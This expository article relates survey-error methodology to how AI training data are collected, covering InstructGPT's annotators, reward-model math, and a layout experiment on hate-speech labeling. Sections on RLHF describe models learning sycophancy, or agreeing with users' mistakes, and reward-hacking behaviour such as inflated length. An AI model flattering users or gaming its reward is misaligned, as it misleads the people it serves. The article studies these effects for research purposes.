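# How data collection procedures shape the behavior of trained AI systems

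## Survey error and how AI systems learn from people

Many AI systems learn part of their behavior from records of what people did or preferred. A robot arm can learn to fold a shirt from recordings of a person steering it through the task. A chatbot can learn how to answer from examples written by paid workers and from their judgments of which of several answers is best. Someone has to recruit these workers, write their instructions, design the screen they use and choose which items each one sees. The people who label, rate or demonstrate make up the annotator pool. The instrument is the screen they use, including its wording, answer options and instructions.

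These choices can change how a model behaves. A chatbot might hedge, flatter or refuse more than its developers intended because of who rated its answers or how the rating form was laid out. A disposition is a stable tendency of this kind that shows across many inputs. A collection effect is a difference in a trained model's behavior that comes from how developers collected its data. A fingerprint is a collection effect distinctive enough for an investigator to trace back to the procedure that caused it.

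Survey researchers have worked on a closely related problem since the 1940s. They also collect people's answers on forms, and they have learned that the answers depend partly on who asks, who responds and what the form looks like. In *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argued that this knowledge also applies to collecting training data and that AI researchers had made little use of it.

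### Total survey error

Total survey error is a framework that lists every source of error in a survey, from choosing whom to ask to recording the answers. *Survey Methodology* (Groves, Fowler and colleagues, 2009), a standard textbook, follows a survey through its stages and treats each error as a gap between one stage and the next. There are two kinds of error, those of representation and those of measurement. A survey that estimates the share of American adults without health insurance can illustrate both.

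Representation concerns who ends up in the data. Coverage error occurs when the list researchers sample from leaves out part of the population or includes people outside it. A list of landline numbers, for example, misses everyone who has only a mobile phone. Sampling error is due to chance, since a thousand adults picked at random will never match the country exactly. Nonresponse error occurs when the selected people who refuse or don't pick up differ from those who answer.

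Measurement concerns what researchers learn from the people they reach. A question lacks validity when it fails to capture the concept behind it. For example, a plan that pays for almost nothing may still count as "insurance" on the form. Measurement error is the gap between a person's true answer and the one they give, perhaps because the wording was confusing. Processing error occurs when someone later mistypes, miscodes or wrongly edits the response. Groves and colleagues also list adjustment error, which comes from the weights that statisticians apply at the end to make a sample resemble the population.

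Any of these errors can be systematic or random. In *The total survey error framework*, a section of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, Matthew Salganik asks the reader to imagine running the same survey 1,000 times. Bias is the distance between the average of the 1,000 estimates and the truth. Variance is how much the estimates scatter around their own average. The usual summary of the two is the mean squared error, the average squared distance between estimate and truth:

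mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose one survey of the uninsured has no bias but a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Its mean squared error is 0 + 16 = 16. Another survey runs 1 point too high on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points, so its mean squared error is 1 + 4 = 5. The biased survey will usually be closer to the truth. A large dataset can also mislead, because interviewing more people shrinks the variance but not the bias. A survey that recruits in doctors' waiting rooms will undercount the uninsured at any sample size, because people with insurance visit doctors more.

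In *Total survey error*, a review of the framework's history, Groves and Lyberg (2010) concede that the designs needed to estimate each component of error are burdensome and that most surveys do without them. They see the framework's lasting value at the design stage, where researchers have to trade errors against each other and against cost.

### Interviewer effects and mode effects

An interviewer effect is a kind of measurement error, the part of the variation in answers that comes from which interviewer collected them. In the classic American example, Black respondents answer questions about both attitudes and behavior differently depending on whether the interviewer is Black or white. Most interviewer effects are smaller and less visible. *Interviewer effects on abortion reporting*, a study of household surveys in Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and the Indian state of Rajasthan, cites a range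 of 1 to 12 percent of the variance in face-to-face answers, with most effects below 2 percent. Even a small effect can damage the results when each interviewer conducts many interviews. Complex, sensitive, open-ended and non-factual questions are the most susceptible, and the question "which of these answers is better?" often fits at least two of those descriptions.

A mode effect is a difference in answers caused by the channel or format used to collect them, such as phone versus web, or one screen versus two. *How do Modes of Data Collection Affect the Measurement of Demographic Key Indicators?* (2026) distinguishes two causes. Different people may agree to take part in a phone survey than in a web survey, or the same people may answer differently in each. The paper also notes that a mode effect is the difference between two biases, so it does not by itself show which mode is closer to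 the truth.

The format of a survey question with several possible answers has a well-established effect on the data. A survey can show one list and ask respondents to select all that apply, or it can ask a separate yes/no question about each option. According to Eckman and colleagues' review, the yes/no format collects better data because it makes people consider every option. Eye-tracking studies show that people do not read all of a select-all list. A drawback of the yes/no format is that some people tend to say yes whatever the question. A randomized experiment on labeling hate speech has since found a comparable format effect among AI data workers.

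### How people answer a question

Psychologists who study surveys divide answering a question into four steps. A person works out what the question and answer options mean (comprehension), searches memory for relevant information (retrieval), combines what comes to mind into a judgment (integration), and fits that judgment to one of the options (mapping). People can move back and forth between the steps. For instance, reading the options may change what someone takes the question to mean.

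A worker who rates a chatbot's answer from 1 to 7 goes through the same steps. The worker has to understand the user's request and the word "quality", recall what they know about the topic, weigh a factual slip against a friendly tone, and decide whether the result is a 5 or a 6. Each step can fail separately. If the worker misreads the request, that is a comprehension error, and a better rating scale will not fix it.

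All this takes effort, so people often satisfice, which means they give a good-enough answer. They might choose the first acceptable option or rely on whatever comes to mind first. Stronger forms include straightlining, or picking the same scale position for every question in a grid. Respondents who notice that each "yes" triggers follow-up questions also learn to say "no", which is called motivated misreporting. A labeling screen that opens three extra fields whenever a worker flags a problem creates the same incentive.

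Opinion questions carry an additional risk because people often don't have an opinion already and form one on the spot, influenced by the context of the question. After one extremely hateful post, the next may look mild (a contrast effect). Later judgments can also shift toward an earlier item (assimilation). Eckman and colleagues expect the feedback used to train chatbots to be especially vulnerable to these effects because so much of it consists of opinions.

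### Imitation learning and preference tuning

Imitation learning, one of the two main ways AI systems learn from people, trains a model to reproduce recorded human actions or texts. A person performs the task while a computer records what the person sees and does at each moment. Developers then train the model to predict the action from the situation. After training, the model acts by carrying out the actions it predicts. For a robot, the situation may be a camera image and the action a movement of the arm, which the person produces through a demonstration interface such as a joystick or a motion-tracking glove. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the example answer so far, and the action is the next word.

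Preference tuning trains a model toward outputs that people rate higher or choose over others. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard historical example, OpenAI's InstructGPT. InstructGPT is old by the field's standards, but Eckman and colleagues single it out as unusually well documented, down to pictures of the labeling screen. Its developers started from GPT-3, a model trained to continue internet text, and followed three steps.

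1. Workers wrote example answers, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts. The workers had written 11,295 of those prompts themselves; only 1,430 came from OpenAI's customers.
2. Workers ranked between four and nine model answers to the same prompt, and the developers trained a reward model, which is a model that predicts human ratings. This step used about 33,000 prompts, four fifths of them from customers.
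3. The developers let the language model answer about 31,000 further customer prompts, scored the answers with the reward model, and adjusted the language model to earn higher scores. No person rated anything in this step. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from the version that imitated the workers.

The reward model turns choices into numbers in a simple way. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and training treats the difference between two scores as the log odds that a worker prefers one answer to the other. Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of 1 point means a 73 percent chance that the worker prefers the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of 2 points means 88 percent. For each pair of a winning answer y_w and a losing answer y_l, training reduces the quantity

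loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where σ is the function that converts log odds into a probability. A ranking of four answers yields six such pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The formula contains no term for the reason behind a choice. If workers prefer long answers because length looks like effort, the reward model has as much cause to score length highly as it has to score accuracy.

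### The people behind InstructGPT

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. To screen candidates, the researchers checked how often each one agreed with them on which texts were sensitive and on how to rank answers, and they graded the candidate's written responses to delicate prompts. They also asked which topics and cultural groups the candidate felt able to judge. The cutoffs were soft, at about 75 percent agreement and a writing score of 6 out of 7. Selecting for agreement with the researchers narrows the range of judgments in the pool before any work begins.

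The makeup of this group is only partly known. In a voluntary, anonymous survey, 22 percent of respondents gave their nationality as Filipino, 22 percent as Bangladeshi and 17 percent as American. About three quarters were under 35, and almost nine in ten had a university degree. These figures are the field's best-known description of an annotator pool, and later papers often repeat them to describe the InstructGPT workforce. But only 19 people, fewer than half the team, answered the survey. Each 22 percent figure therefore represents about four people, and nonresponse may have biased the results.

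Ouyang and colleagues were open about whose preferences the model learned. They named the contractors and also themselves, since they wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They also named OpenAI's customers, who supplied the prompts. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted these customers from a waiting list that had started with its employees.

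Ouyang and colleagues ran two checks on whether the choice of workers mattered. In the first, a separate group of contractors, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT over GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original team. In the second, the researchers split their workers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the preferences of workers they had learned from with 72.4 percent accuracy, and those of the other workers with 69.6 percent. These results are somewhat reassuring, but the new contractors came from the same vendors, and both checks varied only the people. Neither could detect an error that all the workers shared because they read the same instructions on the same screen. The researchers called for more study of how instructions and interface design affect the data and, through it, the model.

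### Matching survey errors to training data

*Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a course for survey researchers, matches survey errors with labeling errors. Interviewer effects correspond to annotator effects, and gaps in the sampling frame correspond to missing annotators. The table below extends this mapping and adds an example of each error from InstructGPT. The examples show where an error could enter, but they don't show that one did.

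| Source of error | In a survey | In training data | Where it could enter in InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The list of people misses part of the population | Recruitment misses some kinds of workers; the prompts miss some kinds of use | Workers came through two vendors, most prompts for ranking from OpenAI's customers |
| Sampling | Chance decides who is in the sample | Chance and budget decide which workers judge which items, and which candidate answers they see | Four to nine answers per prompt, and in most cases a single worker to compare them |
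| Nonresponse | People refuse or stay out of reach | Workers decline a task, quit or skip items | Workers skipped unclear prompts and topics beyond their expertise |
| Validity | The question misses the concept | "Better" on the form differs from what developers want | Helpfulness outranked truthfulness and harmlessness during training, while the final evaluation reversed the order |
| Measurement: the person | Respondents misunderstand, forget or satisfice | Workers misread, tire or satisfice | Workers on the training team agreed with each other 73 percent of the time |
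| Measurement: interviewer effect | Answers vary with the interviewer | Labels vary with the worker who produced them | About 40 people supplied all the rankings |
| Measurement: mode effect | Answers vary between phone and web | Labels vary with the screen, scale or device | A 1-to-7 rating and a set of yes/no questions for each answer, then a ranking |
| Processing | Staff miscode or mistype | Developers filter, merge or convert labels | The developers turned rankings into pairs and dropped ties |

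When searching for the source of an error, it helps to regroup these rows by where the error enters: the prompts, the candidate responses, the people or the instrument. InstructGPT offers plausible examples of errors from the prompts and the instrument. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training prompts contained too few false premises for the model to learn to reject them. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The researchers suspected that this hedging came from the instructions, which had told workers to reward modesty about what one knows. Workers may then have favored answers that hedged, and the reward model may have learned that preference. If so, the hedging resulted from how the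 data was collected, but the researchers did not retrain the model with different instructions, so this explanation remains an informed guess.

Candidate responses limit what workers can express. Most of the answers that workers ranked came from models at the imitation stage, and a worker who disliked all of them could only say which was least bad. The choice of workers can also bias the data if people's willingness to do the work is linked to the judgments they make. Eckman and colleagues give the example of a keen cyclist annoyed by cars in bike lanes, who is more likely than most people both to sign up to label photographs of possible violations and to see violations in them.

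### Where the comparison strains

A survey usually asks people about themselves, whereas a labeler judges something outside, such as a photograph or a chatbot's answer. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put the difference in symbols. In the classical model of a survey answer, a report equals the respondent's true value plus an error. In labeling, the true value belongs to the item, so the label that worker i gives item j on occasion t is

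Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

where μ_j is the item's true label, β_j the error that comes from the item's own difficulty, ρ_i the worker's stable tendencies and σ_ijt the noise of the moment, such as fatigue or distraction. A survey interviewer effect corresponds most closely to ρ_i.

That equation assumes that a true label exists. One usually does for a question like "is there a bicycle in this picture?", but there may not be one for "which of these poems is better?" Chew and colleagues therefore offer a variant in which each worker has their own true value. Survey researchers have also debated this issue. In *Refining the Total Survey Error Perspective*, Smith (2011) argued that "error" should cover only departures from a true value, and that a framework covering other differences between measurements should use the term "variation". By that standard, much of the disagreement among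 people who rate chatbots is variation rather than error.

The worker's role is less settled than a survey respondent's. Someone who picks the better of two answers reports a personal judgment, as a respondent does. A worker who sorts posts according to a rulebook acts as a coder, the person who turns open-ended survey answers into categories. A worker who draws questions or demonstrations out of other people resembles an interviewer. The chatbot can also take the interviewer's place, because its replies in a live conversation influence what the worker types next and thus what the worker later rates. So the same careless habit would count as measurement error, processing error or an interviewer effect, depending on the task.

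Labeling is also far more repetitive than answering a survey. Survey respondents answer many different questions and then stop, while labelers see similar items again and again and often continue until they choose to quit. If InstructGPT's 40 contractors had shared the ranking work evenly, each would have handled more than 800 prompts. Repetition may make workers more skilled or more bored, and it gives each worker's habits a lot of weight in the data.

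Surveys and training data also serve different purposes. A survey estimates a quantity in a population, such as the share of uninsured adults. Training data are used for prediction, so the model has to learn a pattern it can apply to items that nobody has labeled. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter note that the word "representative" also differs in meaning between the two fields. Survey researchers want groups to appear at their true frequency, while machine learning researchers often oversample rare cases so that the model can learn them.

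Random mistakes also affect surveys and trained models differently. When a survey averages numerical answers, such as hours of television watched, random overstatements and understatements tend to cancel out as the sample grows. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, show that random labeling errors generally do not cancel out for a model that sorts items into two classes. Suppose 10 percent of posts of a certain kind are truly hateful, and workers flip one label in ten at random. They will wrongly flag 9 percent of all such posts and wrongly clear 1 percent, so a model trained on their labels learns a rate of 10 + 9 − 1 = 18 percent, no matter how many labels of the same quality are collected.

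Several researchers have tried to build a total error model for machine learning. Gruber and colleagues connected the survey framework to uncertainty in predictions. Puts, Salgado and Daas (2024), in *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics*, went further and proposed a "Total Machine Learning Error" model for statistical offices, which treats the training set as a sample and the labels as imperfect measurements. They acknowledge an objection by Saidani and colleagues (2023), who called it a challenge to translate survey errors to machine learning, and agree that many of the errors are hard to quantify. These proposals deal with supervised learning, in which a model learns directly from labels. In preference tuning, by contrast, ratings train a reward model, which is then used to optimize the chatbot, and an error can grow or shrink at either stage.

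## Theory: how a flaw in data collection becomes model behavior

Some flaws in data collection fade during training, while others end up stronger in the model than they were in the data. The outcome depends largely on whether the flaw correlates with some feature of the answers, because a reward model's only input is the text of the prompt and the answer.

### Flaws tied to the answer and flaws tied to the screen

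Statisticians call the formula that links reward scores to workers' choices the Bradley-Terry model. Let q(x, y) be the quality of answer y to prompt x, in whatever sense the developers care about. Now suppose the labeling procedure also leads workers to favor a feature that has nothing to do with quality. Length can again serve as the example. Let f(y) be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. The probability that a worker picks y over y′ is then

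P(y beats y′) = σ(q(x, y) − q(x, y′) + β[f(y) − f(y′)])

where β is the strength of the unwanted preference in log odds. If two answers are equally good and only one is long, the long one wins with probability σ(β). For β = 0.2 that is 55 percent, a tilt that a developer skimming the labels would hardly notice.

The score that best fits these choices is r(x, y) = q(x, y) + βf(y). More labels from the same procedure only make the estimate of that sum more precise.

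A preference for whichever answer appears on the left of the screen works differently. Call its strength γ, and let d be the true difference in quality between the two answers. If the software places answers at random, the first answer wins with probability

½σ(d + γ) + ½σ(d − γ)

When the answers are equally good, this is exactly 50 percent for any γ, so no type of answer gains. Randomization turns the position bias into noise, but the noise makes the reward model underestimate differences in quality. An answer with a lead of d = 1 should win 73 percent of the time. With a strong position bias of γ = 2, it wins only 61 percent of the time, and the reward model infers a lead of 0.45. These results depend on randomization. If the labeling tool always shows the newest model's answers on the left, position is correlated with that model's style, and the reward model will learn to reward the style.

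A flaw can still influence training even if it affects only some of the labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, considered workers whose preferences shift under stress. (RLHF, short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for preference tuning with a reward model.) If stress affects 20 percent of the labels and raises the chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by 15 percentage points in those labels, the overall choice rate moves from 50 to 53 percent and the gap in reward grows by 0.12. These numbers are illustrative, and there is no direct evidence yet that stress has shifted a real preference dataset this way. The same arithmetic would apply to other partial flaws, such as badly worded instructions that only one vendor's workers received.

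### How tuning amplifies a small preference

Once the reward model is ready, developers adjust the language model to earn higher scores. Let π₀(y|x) be the probability that the old model gives answer y to prompt x, and π(y|x) the same probability for the tuned model. Training tries to maximize

average reward − κ × KL(π, π₀)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π/π₀) over the tuned model's answers, and it measures how far the model has moved from π₀. The number κ sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement.

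The best possible π follows from a short argument. Making an answer slightly more likely earns its reward r and costs κ(log(π/π₀) + 1). At the optimum this net gain must be the same for every answer, because otherwise training could still improve the total by moving probability from one answer to another. So r − κ log(π/π₀) is constant across answers, which gives

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/κ) / Z(x)

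where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now put in r = q + βf and compare a long answer with an equally good short one. The quality terms cancel, and the odds of the long answer grow by a factor of exp(β/κ). If long and short answers have the same spread of quality, the same factor applies to long answers as a group.

With β = 0.2 and κ = 0.1, the factor is exp(2), or about 7.4. Suppose 10 percent of the old model's answers were long, which means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.11. Tuning raises the odds to 0.82, so about 45 percent of the new model's answers are long. A 55 percent choice rate among workers has more than quadrupled the feature's share. The result is very sensitive to κ:

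| KL penalty κ | Factor by which the odds grow (β = 0.2) | Share of long answers after tuning, from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 45% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 86% |

Tuning amplifies sound preferences in the same way, so if workers pick the more accurate of two answers 55 percent of the time, it amplifies that preference for accuracy, as developers want. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the tuned model reproduces the workers' choice rates only if κ = 1 and the old model gave every answer the same probability. With no penalty, a 51 to 49 split among workers produces a model that always gives the majority's answer. The paper describes this as a bias of the algorithm, which is correct if the goal is to represent a population's tastes. When the labeling screen causes the split, the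 same algorithm turns a slight artifact into a regular behavior of the model.

The artifact can also be a matter of degree, such as how familiar a text sounds. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) models a preference for familiar text by adding a term α log π₀(y|x) to the reward, which gives a bonus to answers that were likely under the old model. Tuning then raises the old probabilities to the power 1 + α/κ. If the old model told two equally good jokes in a 60 to 40 ratio, a power of 3 makes it 77 to 23. To check that such a bonus exists, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct and estimated α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the model used to measure familiarity. These estimates support a positive α, but they can't be used directly in the exponent because they are based on likelihood per token (a word or piece of a word), while the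 formula uses the likelihood of the whole answer.

### How far the derivation holds

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved a more general version, with flattery as their main case. Tuning makes a behavior more common exactly when the behavior is positively correlated with exp(r/κ) among the old model's answers. For a yes/no behavior, the size of the change also depends on p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of the old model's answers that showed the behavior. A behavior the old model almost never showed therefore stays rare. For example, multiplying the odds by 7.4 takes a behavior from 0.01 percent of answers to only about 0.07 percent.

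They also showed that the bias among workers that matters is the average log odds of the flattering answer winning, taken over pairs in which one answer flatters the user and the other corrects them. This average can be negative even when flattering answers win most comparisons. If ten kinds of pair are equally common, and the flattering answer wins 55 percent of the time in nine of them and 10 percent of the time in the tenth, it wins 50.5 percent of comparisons overall. But the log odds add up to 1.8 for the nine mild preferences and −2.2 for the strong one, so the average is negative, and an auditor who only counted wins would get the direction of the bias wrong.

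To test the theory, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement earned the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. As a simple substitute for tuning, they then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more candidates increased agreement with the user's mistake on questions where the reward favored it and reduced it on the others. This is good evidence that a reward favoring agreement makes a model agree more, but the experiment started from finished reward models, so it can't show that the people who labeled the data caused the reward models to favor agreement.

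An older experiment on length resembles the worked example. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) used a dataset of human judgments on answers to questions, in which the longer answer won 55.7 percent of the time. Tuning a small model with κ = 0.04 raised the average length of its answers from 100 to 230 tokens, and only 2 percent of the gain in reward came from anything other than length. Tripling the penalty held the average to 120 tokens, as the formula predicts, but made almost no difference on two other datasets. The 55.7 percent includes long answers that deserved to win, so it doesn't measure β.

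The derivation rests on several assumptions that real training meets only in part:

- The reward model has learned β correctly. In practice it has limited data and capacity, and may over- or underestimate the workers' preference.
- The feature is unrelated to quality among the old model's answers. If long answers also tend to be worse, the quality term pulls the other way. With a small κ, a few answers with extremely high scores can decide the outcome.
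- Training reaches the optimum. Developers often stop earlier, which limits the drift.
- Rewards are in log odds. As *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out, multiplying all rewards by some number has the same effect as dividing κ by it. A penalty of 0.1 therefore means little unless the developer also reports the scale of the reward.
- Tuning happens once. If developers repeat it and measure drift from the latest model each time, k rounds have the same optimum as a single round with the penalty κ/k, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Two rounds at κ = 0.1 would take the feature from 10 to 86 percent. The same paper found that repeated rounds gave better answers in practice than one round with a lower penalty, so the equivalence is incomplete.

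The same problem arises without a reward model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains the language model directly on the comparisons, aims at the same optimum under the same choice model. It also splits a tuned model's error into a part that can shrink as the data grow and a part that comes from the training objective and can remain even with unlimited data. An artifact like β belongs to the second part because the procedure builds it into the target.

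### Why the number of workers matters more than the number of labels

Workers also have individual habits. One likes bullet points and another distrusts them, and across a large team such tastes partly cancel. Survey statisticians have a formula for how much they cancel, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of labels per worker and ρ is the share of the variance in labels due to differences between workers. Dividing the total number of labels by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent labels that would yield an equally precise average.

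For InstructGPT's 40 or so workers and 33,000 ranked prompts, an even split gives m = 825 prompts per worker. If ρ is 0.02, which would be at the high end of most interviewer effects in surveys, the design effect is 1 + 824 × 0.02 = 17.5, and the effective sample is about 1,900. Having the same workers rank twice as many prompts would add only about 50 to the effective sample, because with 40 workers it cannot exceed 40/ρ = 2,000. Spreading the original 33,000 prompts over 400 workers would raise it to about 12,500.

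Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI kept the team small because that made it easier to communicate closely with contractors who did the task full-time. Close communication may well have reduced misunderstandings, but a smaller team also gives each worker's tastes more weight.

The formula applies to an average, such as the share of labels that favor long answers, when workers label different items. It is only a rough guide for a reward model, which learns differences between answers. A worker who is harsh about everything is equally harsh about both answers in a pair, so the harshness cancels out when the two are compared, but a taste for long answers still affects the result. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who apply the same formula to preference data, note that nobody has directly measured ρ among the people who rate chatbots. They also stress that correlation between workers leaves the average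 shift unchanged and only makes it harder to estimate. If all 40 workers favor long answers because of the screen they share, the design effect does not reflect the resulting shift.

A model trained only once, though, keeps the sampling error from its particular group of workers. Suppose workers' preferences for length average zero in the population, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log odds. The average preference of 40 randomly chosen workers will typically be off by 0.5/√40, or about 0.08. With κ = 0.1, an error of that size multiplies or divides the odds of a long answer by about 2.2. A model that gave long answers 10 percent of the time could end up near 20 percent or near 5 percent, depending on which workers were hired.

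### Distortion in imitation learning

Imitation learning has no reward model and no κ. A model that fits its demonstrations well shows a feature about as often as they do, so an artifact in 55 percent of demonstrations should appear in about 55 percent of outputs. The distortion arises before training, when what the computer records differs from what the person meant to do.

Li, Cui and Sadigh (2025), in *How to Train Your Robots?*, who compared three ways of controlling a robot arm, express this in a formula. Writing T for the physics of the robot and its surroundings, it is

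(s, a) ∼ φ_x(π_H(s), T)

The human's intended policy, π_H, is what the person would have the robot do in each situation s. The person has to express that policy through a device x, and φ_x stands for everything the device does to it. The result is a recorded pair of a situation s and an action a. A joystick, for instance, makes it easy to move in straight lines, so a person who would naturally reach in a curve may produce a series of straight segments. The robot then learns to move in segments, and more demonstrations with the same joystick would teach it those segments more accurately rather than restore the curve.

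Some distortions lose information altogether. In kinesthetic teaching, a person guides the robot's arm by hand while the computer records its positions. The robot later replays the movement, and the computer works out each action from the gap between the arm's current position and the next recorded one. This works in open space, but pressing down on a bottle of hand sanitizer takes force, which the recorded positions don't contain. The replayed arm may not push hard enough, even though the person intended the right action and the positions were recorded correctly. Li and colleagues had no force sensor, so when a replay failed, they ran it again and added the error from the previous attempt to the commands.

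The formula does not specify φ_x. To find out what a device does, researchers have to vary the device while keeping the person and the task the same. The same idea applies to text, where a small answer box may shorten the examples workers write.

### Separating the sources of labeling error

Researchers can sometimes use statistics to separate the sources of distortion in judgments. Chew and colleagues do this with an equation for labeling error that has separate terms for the item, the worker and the moment. When workers sort claims into true, false and unverifiable, an ambiguous claim about a new study can mislead everyone. A worker without medical knowledge may get health claims wrong every time, and a tired worker may mislabel a claim they labeled correctly the day before.

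The variant in which each worker has their own true label adds a fourth component, interpretation:

μ_ij = μ_j + δ_ij

where μ_j is the shared reading of the item and δ_ij is the worker's own lasting departure from it. Two people may disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive and each stand by their answer months later. Neither has made an error by their own standard. In all versions, the components add up on a hidden scale of log odds, so their effects on the odds of a given label multiply.

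Chew and colleagues tested the framework on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had decided whether the second sentence of each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained their choices in writing. Two months later, they reviewed all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them. The researchers then estimated how much of the variation came from each source, using three definitions of a good label.

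When an error meant a departure from the consensus, items varied most (a variance of 0.55), followed by annotators (0.09) and labeling rounds (0.05). Ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers had identified ambiguous items from the pattern of the labels. When an error meant a label that the annotator later rejected, annotators varied most (1.41) and items hardly varied. In the third analysis, of whether a reviewer accepted an annotator's label, the reviewer's strictness mattered most (1.16), followed by the item (0.94) and the particular pairing of annotator and reviewer (0.23).

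Chew and colleagues conclude that all four components are real and that this task has no single shared truth. The first conclusion is well supported for this dataset, but the second is less well supported. By their own rule, individual truths should make the variance between labelers, and between pairings of labeler and reviewer, far exceed the variance between items. Both were smaller than the item variance. With only four annotators, one unusually strict person could also account for much of the reviewer effect.

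The same results show that an assumed value of ρ is unreliable. Differences between annotators account for about 2 percent of the total variance in whether a label agrees with the consensus, while differences between reviewers account for about 21 percent of the total variance in whether a label is accepted. At a ρ of 0.2, InstructGPT's 40 workers could never supply more than 200 effective labels, however many prompts they ranked.

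Each component would affect training differently. Momentary noise weakens the real signal, as a randomized screen position does. Workers' stable tendencies cancel only if there are many workers. If an item misleads everyone, relabeling it can't remove the error. The fitted models have no separate term for the effect of the instructions or the screen, so if everyone sees the same screen, its effect looks like part of the true label. Chew and colleagues list such task and order effects as future work. They studied only the labels and trained no new model on them, so the link to model behavior still rests on the theory above.

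### Can a better noise model remove the error?

A reasonable objection is that developers who know that labels contain artifacts can include the artifacts in the model. Statisticians have estimated each worker's reliability and bias alongside the true labels since the 1970s, and analysts can do the same for the people who rate chatbots. In the length example, developers could fit q and β as separate terms, then use only q to score answers during tuning. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction of this kind for flattery, a fixed deduction from the reward of any answer that agrees with a user's mistake. In the worked example, the right deduction would be β, and the feature would stay at 10 percent.

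Inconsistent choices can be useful data. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) accept that a worker who picks A over B in 75 percent of contexts may have a weak but real preference, which a choice model can represent as a probability. They argue that such a model can't distinguish this worker from one who has no opinion, or from one whose choices follow the wording or order of the options. Distinguishing these workers requires a dataset with items repeated across sessions, equivalent questions in different words, randomized option order and information about who gave each label.

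Correcting for a feature like length is hard because developers first have to suspect the feature and measure it. Shapira and colleagues note that their deduction needs a reliable detector of agreement, and that a model in training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Correcting for one feature can also shift the reward to another that often occurs with it, as *Reward Bias Substitution* warns. Singhal and colleagues tried rebalancing their data so that long answers no longer won more often. This worked well on one dataset, producing shorter answers that simulated judges preferred. On another, the correlation between reward and length remained strong, falling only from 0.67 to 0.62. On a third, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, little better than guessing.

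The most basic limit is that no number of comparisons can show how much of the preference for long answers is an artifact and how much is a sound judgment that longer answers are better. In the choice model, adding c times f(y) to the quality of every answer and subtracting c from β leaves the probability of every choice unchanged, for any number c. Developers can randomly assign workers to two versions of the screen and fit a separate β for each. This identifies the difference between the two values but, as with mode effects in surveys, doesn't show which screen is closer to the truth. To learn that, developers need at least some answers whose quality they know from another source, such as a careful check of the facts.

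## Randomized experiments on the labeling screen

To learn how a labeling screen affects labels, researchers can randomly assign workers to different screens. With enough workers on each screen, the groups will be similar in age, politics and everything else, so a large difference in their labels must come from the screen. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) ran such an experiment in *Annotation Sensitivity* and also trained a model on each group's labels. They coined the term "annotation sensitivity" for the effect of collection methods on labels and on the models trained on them.

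### Five layouts for the same tweets

Kern and colleagues chose 3,000 English-language tweets from an older collection of 25,000, deliberately including some that earlier labelers had disagreed on. In late 2022 they recruited 917 US workers through the platform Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of five layouts. All workers read the same definitions and examples of hate speech and offensive language, then labeled up to 50 tweets. Each tweet received three labels under each layout.

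The table shows how often workers flagged tweets under each layout. The last two columns give the balanced accuracy of the models trained on those labels. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of flagged tweets a model correctly flags and the share of unflagged tweets it correctly leaves unflagged. Random guessing gives 50 percent.

| Layout | Flagged as offensive | Flagged as hateful | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hateful |
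|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen: tick hate speech, offensive language, both or neither | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| Two passes: all tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| Two passes: all tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

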